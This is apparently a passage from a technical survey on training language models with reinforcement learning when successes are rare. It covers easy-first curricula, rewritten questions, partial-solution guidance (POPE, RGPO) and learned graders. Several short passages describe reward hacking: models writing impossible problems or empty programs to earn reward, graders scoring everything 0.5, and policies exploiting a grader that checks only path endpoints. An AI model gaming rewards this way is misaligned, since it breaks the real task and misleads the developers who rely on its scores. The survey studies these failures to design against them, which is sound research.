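| Convergence | The same | Until the end of training | Rises abruptly to nearly 100% |

Each step used 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in all. At a pass rate of 0.01%, a full success would turn up about once in 13 steps. At 1%, there would be almost eight per step. The warm-up therefore seems to have made full successes just common enough for training with the strict reward to work. The run used more than 400,000 programs before the jump, and it would have looked like a failure if stopped after 400 steps.

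Partial credit alone stopped helping after about 100 steps, probably because it also rewards programs that are nearly right. Suppose that in a group of 16, eight programs pass 50% of the tests, seven pass 90% and one passes them all. GRPO gives the complete solution an advantage of about +1.4 and each of the seven near misses about +0.9, so together the near misses get more than four times as much reinforcement as the complete solution. If they share a shortcut that can't pass the remaining tests, training makes that shortcut more common. The strict reward favours only the complete solution, giving it +3.87 and every other program −0.26.

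The same plateau and sudden jump appeared with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family. But the warm-up failed on PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles. The share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off, and no program passed every test. The method needs partial solutions that lead towards a complete one, and some tasks may have none that the model can find.

Sun, Cao and colleagues also tried easier puzzles in place of partial credit. They trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and finally on HAS. Training on REGEX, whose puzzles test whether a tape matches a pattern, led to near-complete mastery of HAS. The model had a low success rate on HAS when the intermediate family was COMPR, whose puzzles treat the colours as binary digits and test, for example, whether the number is at least 27. As with the star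 graphs, the easier task helped only when it required the skill needed for the hard one.

### Rewriting the question

A mathematics problem with a single final answer has no tests to pass in part, but a developer who knows the answer can include hints about it in the question. Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cog-DRIFT*, rewrote problems on which Qwen3-4B had failed in all of 64 attempts. Each problem had four versions:

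1. A multiple-choice question with four options.
2. The same question with ten options.
3. A question with part of the answer filled in, such as "1_ _" for 101.
4. The original question.

The model always had to write the answer rather than the letter of an option. Each problem started in the first format and moved to the next when at least half of the model's attempts were correct. An exact checker scored the answers, and the model received a small extra reward for following the required layout.

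Zero successes in 64 attempts can also mean that the problem is broken. The researchers started with 8,922 problems that had zero successes, and GPT-5.4 judged only 5,922 of them complete and answerable. The final training set kept only the 958 on which GPT-5.4's majority answer matched the answer key. This second filter probably also removed some valid problems that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve.

The next table shows accuracy with one attempt per problem. BigMath-Hard consists of problems with no success in 64 attempts, and OmniMATH-Hard contains other hard mathematics problems:

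| Model | Training | BigMath-Hard | OmniMATH-Hard | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.0% | 15.7% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO on the original questions | 6.4% | 16.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Cog-DRIFT | 10.1% | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 0.0% | 5.1% | 15.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | GRPO on the original questions | 0.0% | 4.3% | 12.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Cog-DRIFT | 8.6% | 7.0% | 23.3% |

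Llama's gain on BigMath-Hard is clearer than Qwen's. The researchers chose the problems because Qwen had failed on them, and a fresh sample from Qwen might well include a few successes, as happened with the supposedly unlearnable MATH problems. Ordinary GRPO also raised Qwen's score to 6.4% but left Llama's at zero. Some of the gain may come from memorised answers, since Chen and colleagues describe only their other five benchmarks as held out. Qwen and Llama each improved on four of those five. GPQA normally has four answer options per question, so some of the improvement there may come from practice with multiple choice.

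### How the skill returns to the original format

Chen and colleagues also studied the transfer without reinforcement learning. They trained a model to imitate correct solutions to the rewritten problems, then tested it on the originals. It solved 11.1% after training on four-option questions, 15.5% after ten-option questions and 18.9% after questions with partly filled-in answers, so formats that left more of the answer to the model transferred better.

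Lucky guesses may explain the difference. The untrained model got 33.8% of the four-option questions right, while random guessing would give 25%. If it knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, it knew about 12% of the answers, and roughly two-thirds of its correct answers were guesses. An exact checker accepts a lucky guess, so many of the solutions in the training data may have contained bad reasoning.

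The model had trained on these same problems, so it could also have memorised answers. OmniMATH-Hard, which contains new problems, gives a better idea of what it learned. The untrained model scored 15.7% on it. Imitation on four-option questions alone gave 14.8%, on partly filled-in answers alone 16.2%, and on both formats 18.4%. Adding the original questions made almost no further difference. In reinforcement learning, accuracy on OmniMATH-Hard kept improving with the adaptive order after it had levelled off with an even mixture of formats.

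Someone still has to choose the problems and provide the answers. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write new problems for another model to solve. If the problem-writing model earns more reward when the solving model fails, it can get that reward by writing impossible problems, so they rewarded it only if a separate check found the problem and its answer valid.

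For integrals, the writer supplied the function and its integral, and a program checked the pair by differentiating the integral. As with the Hamiltonian cycles, this gives a hard problem with a known answer without anyone having to solve it. After three rounds, the solver's accuracy on competition integrals rose from 28.8% to 51.0%. R-Zero, a similar method without the independent check, reached 30.5%.

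### What an easy-first order would do for a learned grader

The experiments with star graphs, DELTA and Cog-DRIFT all used exact checks. They show that easier tasks can produce a first success, but not that a learned grader would recognise it.

In principle, the same order of tasks should also help the grader, because each stage gives it more successes to learn from. At a pass rate of 0.1%, 1,000 labelled attempts contain about one success. If training on an easier stage has raised the pass rate on the next one to 20%, 1,000 labelled attempts at that next stage contain about 200. After training on five-by-five star graphs, 1,000 attempts at the hard graphs would contain about 650, so the grader could learn from successes on the hard task itself.

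A higher pass rate also makes the grader's errors less harmful. If a grader accepts 90% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones, 4% of the attempts it accepts are correct when the pass rate is 0.1%, compared with 92% when the pass rate is 20%.

The grader may learn a feature that identifies success only on easy tasks. In star graphs with two vertices per path, for example, every correct answer is the centre followed by the target, so a grader could judge answers correctly by checking only the first and last vertices. On a ten-by-ten graph, that grader would accept any path with the right ends, even if the eight vertices in between were wrong. The policy could easily learn to write such paths, and reinforcement learning would make them more common than real solutions.

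Multiple-choice questions carry a similar risk. A grader trained on them may learn to reject any answer that isn't among the options, which is useless when the original question has no options. Its training data may also lack the kinds of mistakes that only open-ended answers can contain.

Graders trained on easy mathematics keep some of their accuracy on harder problems, but this may not happen at every stage. Before using a grader at a new stage, the developer can label some of the policy's attempts at the new tasks and measure how many wrong ones the grader accepts. This check works even if the policy hasn't solved any of the tasks yet. Once the policy succeeds, the developer can retrain the grader on those successes to replace what it learned from tasks that were too easy.

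### Training the grader and the policy together

Several systems already train a grader alongside the policy, though usually without moving from easier to harder tasks. *RL Tango* trains its mathematics grader for 40 steps first, then updates it once for every three updates of the policy. A small experiment compared training both models with freezing one of them, using 1.5-billion-parameter models on the task of joining the last letters of a list of words. With a frozen grader, the policy made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended up less accurate than one trained on exact rewards alone. With a frozen policy, the grader soon stopped improving.

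Comparisons on other tasks also favour updating the grader. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen grader made more errors as the policy improved, while training the grader and policy together reduced the grader's errors and gave the best results on five benchmarks. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that updating a robot grader on the policy's runs raised success by 8% to 12% compared with a fixed grader, with the same amount of data and policy training.

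Joint training can also fail in ways that matter more when success is rare. *V1* (2026) trains one system to write programs and to score them between 0 and 1, with test results determining the correct score. When scores close to the correct one earned partial reward, the grader learned to score everything 0.5. *V1* fixed this by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the correct one, but that doesn't prevent a grader from scoring everything 0 when successes are rare.

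According to the same project, the grader should not be trained on pairs of wrong programs, because the system can then increase its grading reward by writing empty programs, which are easy to recognise as wrong. Excluding these pairs is practical when successes are common, but at a pass rate of 0.1% they make up 99.8% of random pairs, so excluding them would leave almost no training data. Easier tasks would help because more of their pairs would include a correct program.

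*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) orders the grader's training examples by difficulty, starting with pairs of answers that are easy to tell apart. This grader was more accurate than a conventionally trained one at every difficulty level, with a particularly large gain on some of the hardest pairs. But the policy was trained only after the grader was finished, so its new mistakes couldn't be used to improve the grader.

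The closest approach to a joint curriculum comes from image restoration. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FinPercep-RM*, trained models to turn low-resolution photographs into sharp ones. The first grader gives a single score for overall quality. Later versions also locate small defects, and the policy moves to each stricter version in turn. On one set of 250 images, the quality scores, measured by a separate learned scorer, were:

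| Training | Quality score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.8 |
| Simple grader throughout | 70.5 |
| Strict grader from the start | 72.0 |
| Grader becomes stricter in stages | 73.5 |

The simple grader made the images worse by this measure, while the strict one hardly helped unless training moved to it gradually. This resembles DELTA's warm-up, where an easier reward prepared the model for a strict one, but here the images didn't become harder to restore and success wasn't rare. The grader also learned from 30,000 images with artificially inserted defects rather than from the policy's latest mistakes.

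No one seems to have tested the full combination yet of a policy that starts with almost no successes, tasks that get harder as the policy improves, and a learned grader that is retrained on the policy's attempts at each stage. Star graphs would be a good place to try it. The learned grader could supply all the rewards, and researchers could use the exact checker only to measure how often the grader accepts a wrong path.

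## Partial solutions as a route past zero reward

A developer who has no suitable easier tasks can make the hard task easier by starting the policy partway through a known solution, so that it has to find only the remaining steps. This idea had an early success on Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game on which policies trained with a learned grader scored only about 3,000 points.

### Starting near the end of one successful run

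To reach the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge, a key, a player has to get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, recorded one long successful run and trained a policy backwards from its end:

1. Each episode starts from a saved state near the end of the run.
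2. The policy plays on from there, and PPO trains it on the game's own score.
3. When at least 20% of episodes match or beat what the demonstration scored from that point, the starting point moves slightly earlier.
4. Training ends when the policy succeeds from the beginning of the game.

A 20-step cliff walk shows why this works. At each step, one move leads onwards and the other off the cliff, and the only reward is at the far end. A policy that moves at random finishes about once in a million attempts (0.5^20). If it starts one step from the end, half its attempts succeed, and it soon learns the last move. From two steps away, it has only one new move to learn, so about half its attempts succeed again. If one success is enough to learn a move, the policy can learn all 20 in about 40 attempts by moving the start back one step at a time.

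Salimans and Chen found that training time grew exponentially with the length of the walk when every episode started at the beginning, but only quadratically when the starting point moved backwards from the end.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the policy scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 for the demonstration. It picked up extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about. The policy could improve on the demonstration because it was rewarded for the score, not for resembling the demonstration.

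The result comes from a single run that took two weeks on 128 processors, so it doesn't show how reliable the method is. The policy was also fragile. When the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, the policy's average score fell to 10,000. On two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall, Salimans and Chen couldn't find settings that worked for the whole procedure.

The method needs a game that can restart from any saved state. Restarting partway through a solution is easy with a language model, because a developer can put the opening of the solution into the prompt and let the model continue.

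### How POPE guides the policy

In *POPE* (privileged on-policy exploration), Qu and colleagues apply this to mathematics. They chose competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. The problems were very hard but not impossible for the base policy, whose pass rate on them averaged 0.57% when measured again. At that rate, about 4.5% of the groups of eight attempts used in training would contain a success.

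Qu and colleagues first tried to get more successes without using any solutions. When they rewarded the policy for more random word choices, its output became steadily more chaotic and it solved no more problems. Training for pass@k instead of single-attempt success made the results worse. To encourage variety, that objective also gives weight to failures in groups that contain a success. In a group of eight with one success, the formula for pass@8 gives all eight attempts the same weight, so the update doesn't favor the success over the failures.

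POPE instead uses human-written solutions:

1. Cut each solution at evenly spaced points, and find the shortest opening from which the base policy succeeds at least once. If no opening works, pick a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
2. Add this opening to the problem, with an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops.
3. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided problems. An exact checker compares the final answers.

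The policy reads the human text but never trains to reproduce it. The updates apply only to what the policy writes itself.

The opening should be short. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of the work, compared several lengths and found that the shortest workable opening gave the best results overall. Always giving the first quarter of the solution reduced the number of unsolved problems no faster than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

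### Why not imitate the solutions?

Qu and colleagues argue against the simpler method of training the policy to write the known solutions. They say this damages the policy because human solutions are short and polished, whereas the model's own reasoning is long and includes checks and backtracking. With long training, the policy memorised the solutions and lost the variety it needed to explore, while short training left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

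They also tried a milder form of imitation, training the policy on the human opening followed by its own successful continuation. The table compares both kinds of imitation with reinforcement learning. The hard problems are the ones used in training, but the policy gets no guidance in any test. AIME and HMMT are math competitions.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
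|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Imitation of full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Imitation of openings with own continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| The same with guidance | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
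| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| The same with guidance | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Imitating full solutions made the policy worse at both competitions, but imitation helped in other cases. It gave the video model its first solved puzzles and prepared two olympiad provers for reinforcement learning. In those cases, the examples were already in a form the policy could use, either rendered videos or another model's reasoning. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) similarly combines the model's own reasoning with expert solutions before reinforcement learning begins. In the earlier version of POPE, when the openings came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, imitation followed by reinforcement learning solved more of the training problems than POPE did, but POPE did better on new problems.

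The gain from guidance was moderate when the policy trained only on hard problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning had already raised the pass rate from 0.6% to 13.6%, which would be impossible if every attempt had earned zero reward. Guidance added two points to pass@1 and almost ten to pass@16, so it mainly increased the number of problems the policy could solve. Some of these gains could come from memorised answers, because the policy was tested on problems it had trained on, but HMMT scores also rose.

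### How guided practice helps without guidance

Qu and colleagues use *stitching* to explain why practising with a given opening helps the policy later solve problems without one. Guided practice teaches the policy to finish from a promising intermediate point. To solve the problem alone, it then only has to reach a similar point, much as the Atari policy only had to reach a part of the game that it had already mastered.

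Reaching such a point is easier because reasoning models repeat themselves. In a guided attempt, the policy often restates the problem, goes over the given steps again and backtracks. It therefore practises continuing from text that it might have written without the hint.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the instruction so that the policy had to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the opening. Guided performance improved, but the policy solved fewer problems without guidance. This is what the explanation predicts, although the new instruction may also have affected the policy's reasoning in other ways.

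The transfer may depend on the model. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, point out that methods like POPE improve the policy's success on the guided problem, but this doesn't guarantee improvement on the original problem. In their tests on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, such methods did worse than ordinary GRPO.

Their alternative reduces the credit for successes that depend on the hint. If x is the original problem, g the guided version and y an answer, each guided answer gets the extra weight

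π(y|x) / π(y|g)

An answer keeps nearly full credit if the policy was almost as likely to write it without the hint, and gets very little if it was copied from the hint. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the pass rate is p without the hint and s with it, a correct answer written with the hint keeps p/s of its credit on average. With p = 0.1% and s = 10%, that is 1%.

This correction makes the average update equal to that of reinforcement learning on the original problem, except where GRPO limits large weights. It prevents the policy from learning to depend on hints, but it also leaves the average push towards success as weak as it was without them. Guidance can then help only by making the update less noisy. The method improved a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks by 3.9 points over GRPO. However, the unguided pass rate was already 9.1% on the hard problems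 that Agrawal and colleagues used to illustrate the effect of hints, so the gain is weak evidence about problems with a pass rate of 0.1%.

### Do easy problems help or get in the way?

Adding easy problems was decisive for star graphs, but in POPE it held back learning on the hard ones. Pass@1 on hard problems was 13.6% without easy problems in the mixture, 8.2% with 256 and 2.2% with 1,000. The base policy solved the 256 easy problems about 30% of the time. Using easier ones, with a pass rate of about 60%, left even more hard problems unsolved.

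Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*. Policy gradients get most of their signal from problems that the policy already solves in some attempts. The policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so as it puts more probability on its approach to the easy problems, it may stop sampling approaches that the hard ones require.

In a smaller experiment, they trained the policy on one hard problem and one easy one. When the two problems shared little wording, the policy took much longer to solve the hard problem than when it trained on that problem alone. The effect of a closely related easy problem is unclear, because the main text describes a slight speed-up and the plot's caption describes a slowdown.

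Mixing in easy problems may do some of its harm by reducing practice on the hard ones. Only about a fifth of the mixture with 1,000 easy problems was hard, so with the same amount of training the policy would attempt each hard problem far less often. But less practice probably doesn't explain all of the harm, because it would only slow progress. In the run with 256 easy problems, progress on the hard ones levelled off, while the policy trained only on hard problems kept improving.

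The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Star graphs | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| Hard tasks | Larger graphs | Varied competition problems |
| Result of training on hard tasks alone | No successes | 13.6% pass rate |
| What the useful or added easy tasks teach | The search procedure that the hard tasks need | Methods that may not suit the hard problems |

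The most important difference is probably what the policy learns from the easy tasks. A policy that can search a five-by-five graph knows how to search a ten-by-ten one and only has to search for longer, but solving one competition problem may not provide the idea needed for another. Even Prakash and Buvanesh found that some easy graphs didn't help.

The starting points also differ. On star graphs, training on hard tasks alone achieved nothing, so there was no progress for easy tasks to disrupt. In POPE, the policy could already learn from the hard problems, so easy ones could interfere with that learning.

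Easy problems did some harm in POPE, but they also raised AIME scores from 49.6% to 61.9%, because many competition problems are closer in difficulty to the easy problems than to the hard ones. The policy trained on guided hard problems and 1,000 easy ones solved 14.0% of the hard problems and also had the highest scores on both competitions.

### When guidance pays

POPE fixes the length of each opening before training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead adjusts the length during training so that a target share of attempts succeeds, ideally about half, and shrinks the openings to nothing by the end. This resembles the moving starting point used for Montezuma's Revenge.

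*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the amount of help, but separately for each problem. The method, RGPO, begins with one unguided pass through the training problems. After each pass, it reveals one more piece of a problem's solution if every unguided attempt failed, and hides one if any succeeded. With four unguided attempts per problem, the hint tends to shrink once the unguided pass rate on that problem exceeds 15.9%.

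The guided prompt also contains the policy's previous answer and its score. RGPO keeps a guided answer only if it scores higher than every unguided attempt at the same problem. It then trains the policy to write that answer given the original problem without the hint. This directly trains the transfer that POPE leaves to stitching. Because the policy wrote the answer itself, imitating it should change the policy's style less than imitating a human solution would.

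The method pays for itself in successes found if guided attempts succeed more often than unguided ones. If K attempts are unguided and K_g are guided, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K · (1 − s)^K_g

If all the attempts are unguided, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^(K + K_g), which is lower than with the guided attempts exactly when s is greater than p. For example, if p is 0.1%, s is 10% and there are eight attempts of each kind, the chance is about 57%, compared with 1.6% for sixteen unguided attempts. Even if guidance raised the success rate only to 1%, the chance would be 8.5%.

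This condition concerns finding a success, not learning from it. Phan and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the unguided pass rate improves:

ln(p_after / p_before) ≥ L − D

L is the drop in the imitation loss on the guided successes, and D measures how much those successes differ, in KL divergence, from the ones the policy would find alone. If the two kinds of success have the same distribution, D is 0, and a drop of 2 in the loss multiplies the pass rate by at least 7.4. If D is 3, the same drop does not guarantee any improvement.

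Phan and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where success on hard problems was extremely rare. A hard problem required four difficult decisions with 16 options each, so the policy would make all four correctly by chance only once in about 65,000 attempts. The reference solutions gave systematically wrong advice on three of the eight types of difficult decision. These are the results on new hard problems, without hints:

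| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without guidance | 0.0% |
| GRPO with imitation of the reference solutions | 12.8% |
| RGPO without checking guided answers | 12.8% |
| GRPO with the full solution always visible | 1.0% |
| RGPO | 99.5% |

RGPO accepted only about seven guided answers per run. These were enough because the same few decisions recurred in many problems, which makes the simulation closer to star graphs than to varied mathematics. When the full solution was always visible, the policy learned to copy the final answer. Without the solution, it could only guess among 100 possible answers, which explains the 1.0%.

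On real mathematics problems, RGPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score across four benchmarks from 16.1% to 26.8%, while GRPO raised it to 19.7%. These averages include many problems the base policy could already solve, so they don't isolate RGPO's effect on nearly impossible ones.

### Guided successes and learned graders

Salimans and Chen used the game's score as the reward, and the POPE, Off-Context GRPO and RGPO experiments checked answers against known ones. None of these experiments tested a learned grader, so they don't show whether a grader trained on guided successes would recognise the successes that a policy finds alone.

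The closest evidence is the RGPO simulation without checking, which is equivalent to a grader that accepts every answer. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 12.8% because the policy also learned from guided answers that followed the wrong advice. The simulation didn't include graders between these two extremes.

Guidance, like easier tasks, should make a grader's acceptances more trustworthy by raising the success rate. The grader from the earlier examples accepts 90% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones, so its precision would be 83% at a guided success rate of 10%.

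This assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same, but guided failures may be harder to catch because they start from correct steps. A grader that rewards sound steps could give them too much credit. If it accepted 20% of them instead of 2%, precision would fall to 33%. Even exact answer checking accepts some solutions with bad reasoning. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, the accepted solution reaches the correct answer, 36, partly through an irrelevant remark about perfect numbers.

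False acceptances would also interfere with RGPO's schedule. At the 90% and 2% rates, the grader would accept at least one of eight unguided attempts 15.5% of the time, nearly always wrongly. RGPO would then discard any guided successes that scored no higher and shorten the hint for a problem the policy still can't solve.

Guided attempts could also provide the successes needed to train the grader. At a 10% success rate, 1,000 attempts would yield about 100. But if the developer pairs guided successes with unguided failures, the grader may learn to recognise traces of the hint, such as its notation, as image-based graders learned to recognise the demonstrator.

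A simple precaution is to use guided failures as the negative examples. The same 1,000 attempts provide about 900 of them, and they start from the same hints as the successes, so the grader can't infer the label from the hint. The grader could still reject a correct solution that differs from the known one. That would discourage the policy from finding its own methods, like those the Atari policy found when it beat its demonstration.

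To detect this problem, the developer has to test the grader on successes the model reached without guidance, which are scarce at the start. POPE's training raised the pass rate on hard problems to about 15%. At that rate, 1,000 unguided attempts would provide about 150 successes.
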